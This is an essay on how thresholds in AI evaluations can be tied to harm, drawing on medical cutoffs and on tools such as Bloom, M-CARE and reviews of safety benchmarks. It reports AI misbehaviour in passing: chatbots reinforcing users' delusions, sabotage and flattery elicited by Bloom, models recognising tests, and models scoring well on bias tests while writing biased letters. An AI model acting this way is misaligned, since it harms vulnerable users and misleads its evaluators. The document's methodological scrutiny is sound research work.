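# Justifying cutoffs in AI evaluation: how to link a threshold to harm

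## What a cutoff is and what it can rest on

An AI evaluation is a test of how well an AI system performs a task or how it behaves. Most evaluations give a numerical score to a single output, a conversation or a whole model. Many then turn the score into a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", "symptom present" or "symptom absent". The cutoff, or threshold, is the score at which the verdict changes. A few cutoffs come from a law or an established standard. Many more are project-defined, which means that the people who built or ran the evaluation chose them.

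Readers usually take a verdict as a claim about the world outside the test, so if a model fails a safety evaluation, they infer that it is likely to hurt someone. Harm here means a bad effect on people or the world outside the evaluation, with a stated kind, severity and time span. Impairment is narrower and means that a person or system can no longer do something it is supposed to do, such as hold down a job. An outcome is harm or impairment that somebody has measured, so that they can compare it with the score. A team can state a precise cutoff without making that comparison.

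In an invented example, a project team at a company worries that the company's chatbot encourages delusional beliefs, such as a user's conviction that the neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts. The team uses a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's outputs, to rate each conversation from 1 (no encouragement of the belief) to 10 (strong encouragement). The team flags every conversation that scores 7 or more. One relevant harm would be that the user attacks a neighbour within thirty days, and one relevant impairment would be that he can no longer go to work. Nobody has measured either, so all the team knows about a flagged conversation is that the judge model gave it at least a 7. The units also differ, because each score applies to a conversation while the harm happens to a person, who may have had one conversation with the chatbot or four hundred.

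### Five kinds of basis

A cutoff can rest on five kinds of thing.

- A conventional cutoff rests on habit, a round number or an earlier paper. A school passes every pupil who gets half the marks, because schools have always asked for half.
- A norm-based cutoff marks a position in a reference population. A race gives medals to the fastest tenth of the runners, however fast or slow the field is that day.
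- A judgement-based cutoff comes from experts who follow a stated procedure. Driving examiners agree on how many minor faults a learner may make before failing.
- A model-based cutoff comes out of an explicit risk model with partly estimated inputs. An engineer works out the maximum load of a lift from the strength of the cable and a safety margin, since nobody wants to find the limit by overloading lifts with people in them.
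- An outcome-calibrated cutoff comes from measuring how often the outcome occurs at each score. A gardener who has written down the night temperatures and the dead seedlings for ten years covers the beds whenever the forecast falls below 2 degrees.

The invented 7 could rest on any of these five bases. The team may have chosen it because seven out of ten sounded high, because only one conversation in forty scores that high, or because a panel of psychiatrists read transcripts and put the line there. Each basis supports different conclusions, and none is wrong in itself. If the team has staff to read fifty conversations a day, a cutoff that picks out the fifty highest scores is a good way to choose them, but it would be a mistake to read that cutoff as a statement about harm.

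Medicine has lived with this problem for much longer than AI research has, and two of its best-known cutoffs differ in just this respect.

### Blood sugar: a limit tied to eye damage

Doctors diagnose diabetes in people without symptoms by measuring blood glucose. The main cutoff is a fasting plasma glucose of 7.0 millimoles per litre (126 milligrams per decilitre). A reading of 11.1 millimoles per litre or more two hours after a standard glucose drink also counts. *Definition and diagnosis of diabetes mellitus and intermediate hyperglycemia* (2006) gives both figures and comes from an expert group that the World Health Organization convened with the International Diabetes Federation. Blood glucose varies continuously, and a patient whose level rises from 6.9 to 7.0 shows no visible change.

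*Diagnosing diabetes mellitus* (McCance, Hanson and colleagues, 1997) traces the early, norm-based criteria for diabetes to a statistical rule. A reading after a glucose drink was abnormal if it was more than two standard deviations above the average for healthy people. People with abnormal readings were unusual, but not necessarily ill. The rule also fixes the share of abnormal readings in advance at about 2.5% of the reference population, which, as WHO points out, makes little sense for a disease as common as diabetes.

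Researchers then turned to complications. High glucose damages small blood vessels, and the damage to the retina, called retinopathy, is specific enough to diabetes to serve as an outcome. Some of the most useful data came from the Pima, a Native American people with a very high rate of diabetes, and from two British studies in Whitehall and Bedford. In follow-ups of five to eight years, retinopathy developed almost exclusively in people whose two-hour reading had started above 11.1. The US National Diabetes Data Group adopted criteria that reflected these findings in 1979, and WHO did the same in 1980.

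The fasting limit took longer to settle. WHO had set it at 7.8, which did not match the two-hour limit. In a US survey, about three quarters of the adults with no known diabetes but a two-hour reading above 11.1 had a fasting reading below 7.8. McCance and colleagues therefore compared ways of finding the fasting value that corresponds to 11.1. One way was to divide the share of people with retinopathy who were above the limit by the share of people without retinopathy who were above it, then find the fasting value where this ratio was the same as at 11.1. This gave 6.8. Choosing the fasting value that diagnosed the same number of people gave 6.7. Glucose readings among the Pima form two overlapping humps, and cutting at the dip between them gave 9.3, far above the other two results. McCance and colleagues settled on roughly 7, the level that a working group of the American Diabetes Association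 had proposed.

The eye data determine the diabetes cutoff less precisely than its place in every textbook suggests. The usual method sorts people into tenths by glucose and looks for the tenth in which retinopathy becomes markedly more common. WHO lists three such analyses, which put the fasting cutoff at 6.1, 6.0 and 5.9. Leaving out people with diagnosed diabetes, to avoid the distortion from treatment, changed these to 6.0, 6.1 and 6.4. These analyses counted existing cases of retinopathy. Another study, which counted new cases over eleven years of follow-up, put the fasting cutoff at 7.0. The result also depends on whether the cutoff is set at the bottom or the middle of the tenth in which retinopathy rises. Some retinopathy occurs even at normal glucose levels. *The Association of Retinopathy and Plasma Glucose and HbA1c* reports that, in a Chinese population sample, 15% of the participants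 with retinopathy had normal glucose.

The outcome data therefore narrowed the choice to a band, very roughly from 6 to 7, and continuity with the older criteria helped settle where in that band the cutoff fell. WHO acknowledged the limits of the data but kept 7.0. Its defence was modest but based on harm, namely that the criteria identify a group with significantly more premature deaths and more complications.

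A doctor can also infer from a confirmed reading of 7.0 or more that the patient belongs to a group with a raised risk of early death and of damage to the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart. The reading has to be confirmed because about a quarter of the people whom surveys identify as diabetic from a single test turn out not to have clinical diabetes when retested. The doctor can't conclude that this patient's eyes are already damaged, or that a patient at 6.8 is safe.

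Expert bodies disagreed about where the milder category just below diabetes should start. In 2003 the American Diabetes Association lowered the threshold for "impaired fasting glucose" from 6.1 to 5.6 mmol/L. WHO stayed at 6.1 because the lower threshold would label many more people without evidence that the label helped them, and the people it added had only half the risk of developing diabetes. WHO also suggested that doctors might do better to drop the category and estimate each person's overall risk, treating glucose as a continuous measure. Outcome data can inform the choice of a cutoff, but experts still have to judge how much risk justifies a separate category.

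### Blood lead: a percentile

American doctors compare a young child's blood lead with a reference value of 3.5 micrograms per decilitre, which was derived differently from the diabetes limit. *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value* (Ruckart, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation. A national health survey measures blood lead in a sample of US children aged 1 to 5. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) takes the two most recent rounds of the survey and finds the level that separates the highest 2.5% of children from the rest. This gave 5 micrograms per decilitre in 2012 and 3.5 in 2021. The calculation uses no measurements of illness, intelligence or behaviour, and Ruckart and colleagues state that the value is "not a health-based standard or a toxicity threshold".

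Using a percentile makes sense here because researchers have found no safe level of lead for children, and even small amounts lower IQ and attention. An agency that waited to find the level at which harm begins would have no number to publish. A percentile at least lets an agency direct limited staff and money to the children with the most lead.

But a percentile cutoff moves with the population, even when the harm from a given amount of lead stays the same. In the late 1970s the average blood lead of US children aged 1 to 5 was 15.2 micrograms, more than four times the present reference value, and by 2011–2016 it had fallen to 0.83. HealthDay's *Blood Lead Levels Declining Among U.S. Children* (2026) reports that a smaller share of children reached 3.5 in 2021–2023 than in earlier years, so the top 2.5% probably now begins somewhat lower. Because the cutoff falls as lead levels fall, the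 number of children flagged stays nearly constant. CDC expected the change from 5 to 3.5 to leave national costs about the same, because roughly as many children would be above 3.5 in 2021 as had been above 5 in 2012.

A doctor who sees a reading of 3.6 can conclude that the child has more lead in the blood than about 97.5% of young American children had when CDC set the reference value, and that it is worth looking for the source. The recommended steps follow from that: asking about the home, checking diet and development, giving advice on calcium and iron, and testing again. The doctor can't conclude that the child has lead poisoning, and CDC warns that a child below the reference value, with a reading of 3.4 for example, may still have been harmed. Doctors may recommend medication at a level of 45, which is a separate cutoff for that decision.

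Monroe County in New York State still acts at 5 micrograms, so a child with a reading of 4 has an elevated level by the federal value but not by the county's. WXXI News' *Fewer Monroe County children had elevated levels of lead in their blood* (2026) reports that 217 of the 14,556 children tested in 2025 were above the county's threshold. Neither office is mistaken about lead, since states are free to set their own thresholds for action according to their laws and resources.

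Suppose the team in the invented example had chosen 7 because 2.5% of last year's conversations scored that high. A flag would then support the same kind of conclusion as the lead value, that the conversation is unusual and should be looked at. If the team recalculated the percentile for every new version of the chatbot, a version that encouraged delusions twice as often could still have 2.5% of its conversations flagged.

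### Symptom counts and the requirement of impairment

Psychiatrists have no blood test for most disorders they diagnose, so the score they use is often a count of symptoms. This makes psychiatry the closest medical parallel to an AI evaluation that counts "symptoms" in a transcript.

The standard American manual for diagnosing mental disorders is the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves at least two cutoffs, one for each symptom and one for the pattern of symptoms. In one standard interview, a clinician rates each symptom from 0 to 4 and counts it as present if the rating is 2 or more. The symptom part of the diagnosis then requires at least one symptom of intrusion (such as flashbacks), one of avoidance, two of changed mood or thinking, and two of heightened arousal.

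A person can meet the symptom count and still live and work much as before, so the manual also requires that the symptoms cause clinically significant distress or impairment. Bovin, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Using the World Health Organization Disability Assessment Schedule 2.0 to assess disability*, explain that this condition is meant to avoid diagnosing people whom the symptoms neither bother nor impair. An AI evaluation that borrows a symptom list from psychiatry but applies only the count omits this condition.

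Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who had led the work on the manual's third edition, and Jerome Wakefield, a theorist of mental disorder, argued in 1999 that the condition was a poor remedy for overdiagnosis. In their view, it adds nothing for many disorders, because anyone with the full set of symptoms is bound to be distressed. It also fails to screen out normal reactions, since a grieving person may suffer and function badly without being ill. And it can exclude people who do have a disorder, such as someone with marked tics who is not distressed or impaired by them. They proposed writing better symptom criteria that distinguish a malfunction from an ordinary response to circumstances. The objection also applies to AI evaluations, because evidence of harm after a conversation would not by itself show that the conversation was of the kind the judge model was meant to detect.

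Even a clinician who accepts the condition has to decide how much impairment is "clinically significant", and for a long time there was no agreed number. The fifth edition of the manual dropped the older rating scale for functioning. One candidate to replace it was the WHODAS 2.0, a World Health Organization questionnaire with 36 items about difficulties over the past thirty days, in areas such as getting around, getting along with people and household or work tasks. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 144. The questionnaire had no established threshold for the impairment that a PTSD diagnosis requires.

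Bovin and colleagues set out to supply one. They had questionnaires from 1,109 US veterans, 656 of whom also had a clinical interview in which the interviewer rated their social and occupational impairment. A rating of 2 or more on either item counted as impairment. The researchers then looked for the questionnaire cutoff that agreed best with the interviewers' ratings, after correcting for chance agreement, and arrived at 32. At that cutoff, the questionnaire flagged 77% of the veterans rated as impaired (its sensitivity) and left unflagged 70% of those rated as unimpaired (its specificity).

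This is a stronger link between a score and an outcome than most AI evaluations have, but it is still loose. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, a cutoff of 32 reached 0.47, and cutoffs of 31, 33 and 34 all reached 0.46. An earlier, smaller study had arrived at 40, but its veterans were seeking disability compensation and took the questionnaire as an interview. Among women aged 35 to 59, the best cutoff was 34. For younger women, every cutoff from 28 to 34 did equally well, with poor agreement throughout. All the veterans were seeking care from the veterans' health system, so the figure may not hold for anyone else.

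"Impairment" meant an interviewer's rating of 2 or more on two items that, as Bovin and colleagues acknowledge, were not designed to measure it. Nobody observed these veterans at work or at home. The cutoff of 32 therefore rests on a second cutoff, which itself rests on judgement. Calibration studies often have this structure, and a team that calibrates a judge model against human ratings will face it too.

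### What the testing profession asks for

Educational and psychological testing has written rules for justifying cutoffs. They appear in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint work of three American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME). The current English edition dates from 2014, but the rules described here come from the 1999 edition, as reproduced in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004). Standard 4.19 calls for clear documentation of the rationale for a cut score and the procedure used to set it. Under Standard 4.20, a cut score that separates categories with different meanings should, when feasible, rest on "sound empirical data concerning the relation of test performance to relevant criteria".

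The documentation requirement has no exemption, since anyone who has chosen a number can write down why. Data on outcomes are required only "when feasible", because they often can't be obtained. A licensing board, for example, can't let a random sample of failed candidates practise surgery to see what happens. In such cases the testing profession relies on panels of experts who set the cutoff by a structured method. According to Cizek and colleagues, these panels translate a policy decision into a point on the score scale rather than discover an existing boundary.

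Under the same edition, test makers should also report the measurement error close to each cut score and estimate how many people would land in the same category if they took the test twice. For professional licences, the edition explicitly bars one kind of norm-based cutoff, a pass mark adjusted to control how many candidates pass. The pass mark should depend on the knowledge and skill that the job requires.

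Cizek and colleagues also cite the measurement theorist Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard, the level somebody has decided is good enough for a purpose, and a passing score, the number that represents that level on a particular test. The invented project has only the number. To meet the documentation rule, the team would first have to describe a conversation at the cutoff, for example "the chatbot treats the belief as true and suggests acting on it", and then explain why they think such conversations begin at 7 rather than 6 or 8. This would take a few days and require no outcome data. To call the flagged conversations harmful, the team would also need to know what happened to the users.

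## Finding out where an existing cutoff came from

A team can easily copy a cutoff from an earlier evaluation without copying the reason for it. Before the invented team argues about whether 7 is the right number, it should find out who first wrote the number down and what they wanted it for. This search takes little work compared with collecting outcome data, and it usually shows which of the five kinds of basis the cutoff has.

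### From the number back to a decision

A cutoff rule consists of the number, the scale, the thing scored (an answer, a conversation or a model), the judge model and its prompt, whether a score exactly at the cutoff counts, and what the team does with the result. Once the team has written all of this down, it can follow citations and old versions of the code back to the earliest document in which somebody picked the number instead of copying it.

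1. Who chose the number?
2. What data did they have when they chose it?
3. What decision was it for? Ranking models, picking conversations for a person to read, and triggering stronger safeguards for a whole model (a capability threshold) all need different support.
4. Did anyone compare the score with an outcome?

For the fourth question, agreement with another test doesn't count. Neither does agreement between a judge model and human raters, though that agreement is useful.

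Sometimes the last document in a chain of citations uses the cutoff without explaining it. The reason may still be in an appendix, a configuration file or a reply to a question about the code. Someone who has read only the main text should write "no reason in the main text", because "none stated" implies that they checked all of these places.

Suppose the invented team searches its code and finds the comment "threshold 7, same as Bloom". Bloom is real, so the next step is to look there for where the cutoff came from.

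### The 7 in Bloom

Bloom is an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic that turns a written description of a behaviour into a test for it. A language model carries out each of the tool's four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*).

- **Understanding.** A model reads the description and any example transcripts, and writes out what the test should measure and why.
- **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out.
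- **Rollout.** A model plays the user, and any software tools, in an exchange with the model under test. Each exchange is called a rollout.
- **Judgment.** A judge model scores each rollout from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour was present. A second model, the meta-judge, writes a report on the whole set.

The headline result is the elicitation rate, which is the share of rollouts that score 7 or more.

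One of the four behaviours in the published benchmark, "delusional sycophancy", is very close to the invented team's concern. An AI shows this behaviour when it validates and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of grounding the conversation in reality, for example by encouraging a user who thinks he can communicate telepathically with his pet. For each behaviour, Gupta and colleagues ran three suites of 100 rollouts on each of 16 models, and used Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's own models, for all the evaluator's work. In Anthropic's summary of the results, the delusional sycophancy rate was 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.88 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

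Gupta and colleagues' evidence for trusting these rates is mostly about the judge. They scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that it ranked the transcripts exactly as the humans did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75 and GPT-5 only 0.47. They also grouped the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), and found that Opus 4.1 and the humans agreed most often on the low and high groups. They consider agreement on those two groups to be what matters, because they often use thresholds to decide whether a behaviour is present.

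These results are good evidence that the judge can tell a strong case from a weak one. They help less with where to put the line. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores, so a judge that scored every transcript two points higher than the humans did would still get a perfect 1, while flagging everything that the humans had rated 5 or 6. The three groups are more informative, since the highest begins at 7, but Gupta and colleagues don't report whether a group beginning at 6 or 8 would have matched the humans just as well. Forty transcripts also come to only three or four per behaviour. (A team can correct for a judge's errors once it has measured them, but that is a separate job from choosing the cutoff.)

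A second check used models with a known quirk. For each of ten quirks, such as flattery and deferring to users, the researchers ran Bloom on a model instructed to display the quirk and on the same model without the instruction. The elicitation rates clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the uninstructed model promoted itself about as often. So the rate of scores of 7 or more rises when the behaviour is present. However, the two versions differed in their instructions, and nobody measured a difference in harm.

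The users in Bloom are simulated, so the tool can't capture behaviour that depends on real consequences or on interaction with real people. Gupta and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also acknowledge that they have no ground truth for how common a behaviour is in the models they test.

Gupta and colleagues describe the elicitation rate as a count of severe instances, which explains why the cutoff is high but not why it is 7. Their account of the judge's accuracy gives no reason to prefer 7 to 6 or 8 either. The best clue is that they use the same cutoff for sabotage, delusional sycophancy and "increasing pep", a quirk in which the model gets more and more enthusiastic as the conversation goes on. In one analysis, they also use it as the cutoff for discarding transcripts that are unrealistic or invalid, or in which the model seems aware of the test. The cutoff is much more likely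 to be conventional than derived from harm, because otherwise sabotage and pep would have to become harmful at the same score. The next place to check is the tool's public repository, which holds the configuration files for the experiments.

A team that copies the cutoff of 7 should also check its scale, because the sources differ slightly. Gupta and colleagues describe scores from 1 to 10, while a diagram in Anthropic's summary shows a scale from 0 to 10 for the same score.

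A conventional cutoff causes few problems when Bloom is used as intended, to compare models on one behaviour under the same settings. Bloom can also report the average score, which needs no cutoff. The cutoff becomes a problem when someone describes the flagged rollouts as if they were events in the world. In the quirk experiment, the meta-judge's report on one model described the 24% of rollouts that scored from 7 to 9 as "genuine alignment failures with potentially severe real-world implications". The researchers had instructed that model to behave this way, and the rollouts contain no evidence about the real world.

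The invented team's cutoff of 7 comes from Bloom, a tool for comparing models over simulated five-turn conversations, but the team uses it to flag individual conversations with real users. The decision and the population are both different, and the original cutoff was never based on an outcome. The team may keep 7, but it can't cite Bloom as evidence that harm begins there.

### Clinical limits borrowed from people

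Questionnaires for human patients come with published cutoffs. Some researchers now give these questionnaires to language models and interpret the scores using the same cutoffs, which seem to have a better basis than a round number.

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, did this on a large scale. They addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients, asked them open questions of the kind a therapist might ask, and then gave them about twenty questionnaires. Claude repeatedly declined the role. Among the limits they used were these:

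- On the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, anxiety counts as mild from 5, moderate from 10 and severe from 15.
- On the first part of the ASRS, a screen for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), 4 positive answers out of 6 are a positive result.
- On the Autism Spectrum Quotient, scored from 0 to 50, the common screening limit is 32.
- On the DES-II, a questionnaire about dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings), an average of 30 out of 100 has served as a reference point for a pathological level.

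The first question about origin is easy to answer here, because each limit has a citation. The GAD-7 limits go back to a 2006 paper by Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who had criticised the manual's impairment condition, and his colleagues. But any data supporting these limits came from people. Several of the limits also belong to screening tests, which help a clinician decide whom to examine more closely, and there is no established follow-up examination for a language model. Khadangi and colleagues also had to reword some items, changing "over the past week" to "over your recent interactions with users".

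The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers presented the questions. In its extended thinking mode, ChatGPT scored 12 on the GAD-7 (moderate anxiety in a person) when it got the questions one at a time, and 0 when it got the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. Khadangi and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Grok often recognized a complete questionnaire and then gave answers near the healthy end. But one version of Grok's score on the autism questionnaire rose from 15, far below the cutoff used for people, when it got the items one at a time to 40, well above the cutoff, when it got them all together.

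The researchers then varied the therapist's manner. They ran 100 sessions, 25 in each of four styles, and ended each session by asking the GAD-7 items one at a time.

| Therapist's style | Average GAD-7 score | Sessions at 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, restating each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interview | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declining emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% |

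One session in the last group declined to answer the items, so its figures rest on 24 sessions. The models named the questionnaire correctly in all 100 sessions, so recognising the test can't explain the difference between the styles. The same model could score as severely anxious or as calm depending only on the interviewer's style, so a score of 10 or more in this experiment is mainly evidence about how the interviewer was talking.

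Khadangi and colleagues state that the human limits do not establish a diagnosis, clinical trait or subjective symptom in a language model, but they keep the limits as a common descriptive scale. The limits seem to add little to the description, because the gap between 13.1 and 0.04 is just as wide whether or not anyone calls 13.1 "moderate". The labels do introduce the vocabulary of human illness, which Khadangi and colleagues then have to disclaim. They themselves warn that users may interpret such scores in diagnostic terms.

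Researchers can give models these questionnaires without using the clinical cutoffs. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian and converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. The depression and anxiety scores were the least stable when they repeated the tests and varied the randomness of the models' answers, while the personality scores were stable. The researchers reject a clinical reading of their terms and treat a comparison with the models' behaviour as out of scope. They report "elevated" results for 18 of the 22 models on a scale meant to detect people who present themselves too favourably. Even without a clinical reading, counting elevated scores requires a cutoff, so anyone who wants to reuse that count has to find the cutoff first.

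#### Do the scores go with behaviour?

Cutoffs borrowed from human tests would be easier to defend if a model's questionnaire score predicted its behavior. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked this for sexism, racism and morality. They gave 17 models an established human test for each trait and paired each test with a practical task.

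For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in their stated race, and the researchers compared how well-off the neighbourhoods were. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o rated whether the advice upheld a given moral value. (One model followed instructions too poorly to be part of this comparison.)

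When Jung and colleagues compared the test scores with the practical tasks, the correlations were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative. Models that behaved in more sexist or racist ways tended to have lower scores on those tests. A team that only compared the tests with each other would have concluded that they work, because models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), much as theory and human studies predict. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on the sexism test but wrote letters praising a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit". Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

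The study sets no cutoffs, but its finding matters for them. If better-behaved models tend to get worse scores, a cutoff will tend to flag those models and pass the worse-behaved ones, wherever it is set.

The study pairs each trait with only one task, and a count of stereotyped words is another score, not a direct measure of harm such as a woman losing a job. It also doesn't cover anxiety or depression. Still, its results put the burden of proof on anyone who applies a cutoff set for people to a model, because the tests failed even though they were well established in people and agreed with one another in models.

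### Named disorders of AI models

Some researchers go beyond borrowing human limits and propose disorders specific to AI. Anyone who proposes a disorder needs some kind of cutoff for deciding when a model has it.

The most developed proposal is *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), by Jihoon Jeong, a physician and researcher in South Korea. It sets out a clinical discipline for AI models, from anatomy to treatment. The framework separates a model's trained weights (its "Core") from the instructions and surroundings in which it runs (its "Shells"). Its first list of conditions includes Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome, Canalization Rigidity Disorder and Shell Drift Syndrome, and Jeong says each has operational diagnostic criteria.

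He reports that an imaging tool for looking inside models works and that controlled experiments support the theory of Core and Shells. He acknowledges that the diagnostic criteria have had only limited clinical testing, that a planned index of model temperament has no validation beyond initial case studies, and that the framework for treatment is entirely theoretical.

The companion paper, *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), applies the idea to cases. It provides a 13-section report format, modelled on doctors' case reports, and a collection of 20 cases. One section of each report names the condition and defines its criteria. Another rates the case on four axes: the model's default behaviour, the influence of its instructions, the fit between the two, and the context.

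#### Does a model have to be impaired?

Jeong took M-CARE's four axes from older editions of the DSM, which also had an axis for how well the patient was functioning. None of M-CARE's axes measures functioning, so they leave out the distress or impairment that a psychiatric diagnosis requires.

M-CARE does include the idea of impairment elsewhere. One of its five categories covers conditions in which instructions override the model's own tendencies. Jeong calls these cases pathological when following the instructions produces worse outcomes than the model's default behaviour would have. This is close to an impairment requirement, and a researcher could test it by running the model with and without the instructions.

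The collection as a whole is looser. Another category contains conditions that Jeong includes because they affect how a model responds to instructions, and he says the behaviour in them need not be pathological. One named condition, the Muzzle Effect, rests on a change of 1.1 percentage points in behaviour. Jeong calls it mild but theoretically important. That may well be right, but a reader who sees it in a list of disorders next to "Persistent Delusion Under Feedback" won't guess how small the change is.

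Clarification Aversion Syndrome is the case with the clearest measure of lost function. An autonomous agent called Hazel_OC recorded the instructions its human partner gave it over 30 days. Of 312 instructions, 76 scored at least 3 on a five-point scale of ambiguity. The agent asked no clarifying questions about these 76 and interpreted 54% of them correctly. About a fifth of the misreadings, or roughly seven, meant starting the work again. This took 136 minutes of the agent's time and 51 minutes of the human's, while asking the questions would have taken an estimated 35 minutes.

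This is more than most AI evaluations offer, because wasted working time is an impairment in the sense used here. But the figures come from the agent's own account, and someone still has to judge whether the loss is large enough to matter, since the human partner lost less than an hour in a month. The case also relies on at least one cutoff before the diagnosis begins, the 3 on the ambiguity scale.

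The case summary defines the syndrome in words, as systematically avoiding clarification despite ambiguity. An agent that never asks for clarification in 76 chances clearly fits, but it is unclear whether one that asks ten times does. To classify that agent, a researcher would have to look for a numerical cutoff in the full case report.

The same difficulty arises in the best-supported case, Shell-Induced Behavioral Override. When Jeong gave a model competitive instructions in a game about trust, its cooperation rate fell from 95% to 20%. An index of the effect was 0.75 in that game, 0.65 in poker and 0.10 in chess. Deciding whether the model has the condition when it plays chess would require a cutoff on the index, and these figures don't provide one. A model that competes when told to compete may also just be responding normally to its circumstances, an objection Spitzer and Wakefield would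 have recognised.

Jeong grades the evidence for every case on a scale of four levels.

| Level | Kind of evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-reports, anecdotes and uncontrolled observation | 8 |
| 2 | Structured observation with partial controls | 11 |
| 3 | Controlled experiment, repeated by the same group | 1 |
| 4 | Controlled experiment, repeated independently | 0 |

He says that cases at the lowest level can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. All eight of those cases concern the same agent, Hazel_OC, so they are closer to repeated observations of one subject than to eight independent cases. The grading is good practice, and other evaluation projects could copy it as long as they remember that it rates how well someone has established that the behaviour occurs. A case could reach the top level even if nobody had ever compared its cutoff with harm.

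### Safety benchmarks at large

Bloom and M-CARE may not be typical of the field. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) measure risk mainly or entirely with a binary result, such as biased or unbiased, harmful or harmless, or attack succeeded or failed.

A binary benchmark has a cutoff inside every label, even if it isn't obvious, because a person or a judge model had to decide where "harmful" begins. The final percentage doesn't show where that line was or how far past it each answer went. A model that gives a hundred slightly rude answers can get the same result as one that gives a hundred usable recipes for poison. Tracing the cutoff requires applying the four questions to the labellers' instructions or the judge's prompt.

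Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity. Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the levels in 14 of these, or about one in fifteen of all the benchmarks. Those justifications drew on earlier research, industry standards or AI companies' usage policies. The other 22 benchmarks relied on their authors' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no rationale.

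At most 14 benchmarks base their severity levels on measured harm, and the number is probably lower, because a company's usage policy may forbid something for being embarrassing or illegal, not only for hurting people.

Yu and colleagues also point out that the steps on a severity scale may not be equal. A benchmark that grades answers from 1 to 5 and reports the average counts the step from 1 to 2 as the same amount of harm as the step from 4 to 5, usually without anyone having checked that they match. They say stand-ins for harm, such as how often a model refuses a request, have a similar problem, since halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Their remedies include weighting results by how often each kind of request occurs in real use.

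The review doesn't show that these benchmarks set their cutoffs wrongly. Many answers are so clearly harmful or harmless that any sensible cutoff would classify them the same way. For answers near the cutoff, though, a reader will usually have to trace where it came from without much help from the benchmark's authors.

### The cutoffs side by side

| Cutoff | Basis | Outcome data behind it |
|---|---|---|
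| Bloom: a score of 7 or more out of 10 | Probably conventional, since the same number serves for every behaviour | None in the reported validation, which used human scores for 40 transcripts and models with instructed quirks |
| GAD-7 limits of 5, 10 and 15, applied to models | Borrowed from human patients | None for models; average scores ranged from 0 to 14 with the therapist's style |
| Human limits for ADHD (4 of 6), autism (32 of 50) and dissociation (30 of 100), applied to models | Borrowed from human screening and assessment | None for models |
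| M-CARE: Clarification Aversion Syndrome | Author's judgement, with a definition in words | Working time lost, as reported by one agent |
| M-CARE: Shell-Induced Behavioral Override | Author's judgement, supported by a controlled experiment | Changes in play across five games; no measured harm outside them |
| Binary safety benchmarks (166 of 210) | The rule for each label, which differs between benchmarks | Not counted in the review |
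| Benchmarks with severity levels (36 of 210) | Research, standards or usage policies in 14; authors' judgement, model-generated labels or no rationale in 22 | Not counted separately; at most 14 could rest on measured harm |

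## What a crossing shows when the link to harm is unknown

Most of the AI cutoffs traced so far have no outcome data behind them, but people still draw conclusions about harm when a score passes one. Suppose the invented team flags some conversations and reports that its chatbot is harmful. Written out in full, the team's argument needs six premises:

1. The judge model gave these conversations a score of 7 or more.
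2. In these conversations, the chatbot really did encourage a delusional belief.
3. Harm follows conversations that score 7 or more more often than it follows other conversations, by a known factor.
4. The harm is common enough to begin with that this factor makes it likely, or at least likely enough to matter.
5. The encouragement contributes to the harm, so the user's illness doesn't explain both the high score and what he did later.
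6. The flagged conversations are typical of what the chatbot does in ordinary use.

The team can confirm premise 1 from its records. It can test premise 2 by reading transcripts, and premise 6 by drawing a fair sample of real conversations. But the cutoff is uncalibrated. The team has never compared the scores with what happened to the users, so the evaluation provides no evidence about premise 3. Premises 4 and 5 then don't help, because there is no factor to apply and no association to explain.

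Measurement researchers divide this kind of inference into data, a claim, and a warrant connecting them, as Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. The team's data are the scores, its claim is that the chatbot is harmful, and the missing premise is a large part of the warrant. Scoring ten times as many conversations would improve the data but would not strengthen the warrant.

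*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with an imaginary drug trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but to call the new treatment superior, the researchers must also show that the result holds for other patients and that survival is the right measure when side effects and cost matter too.

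### How far a flag should move the probability of harm

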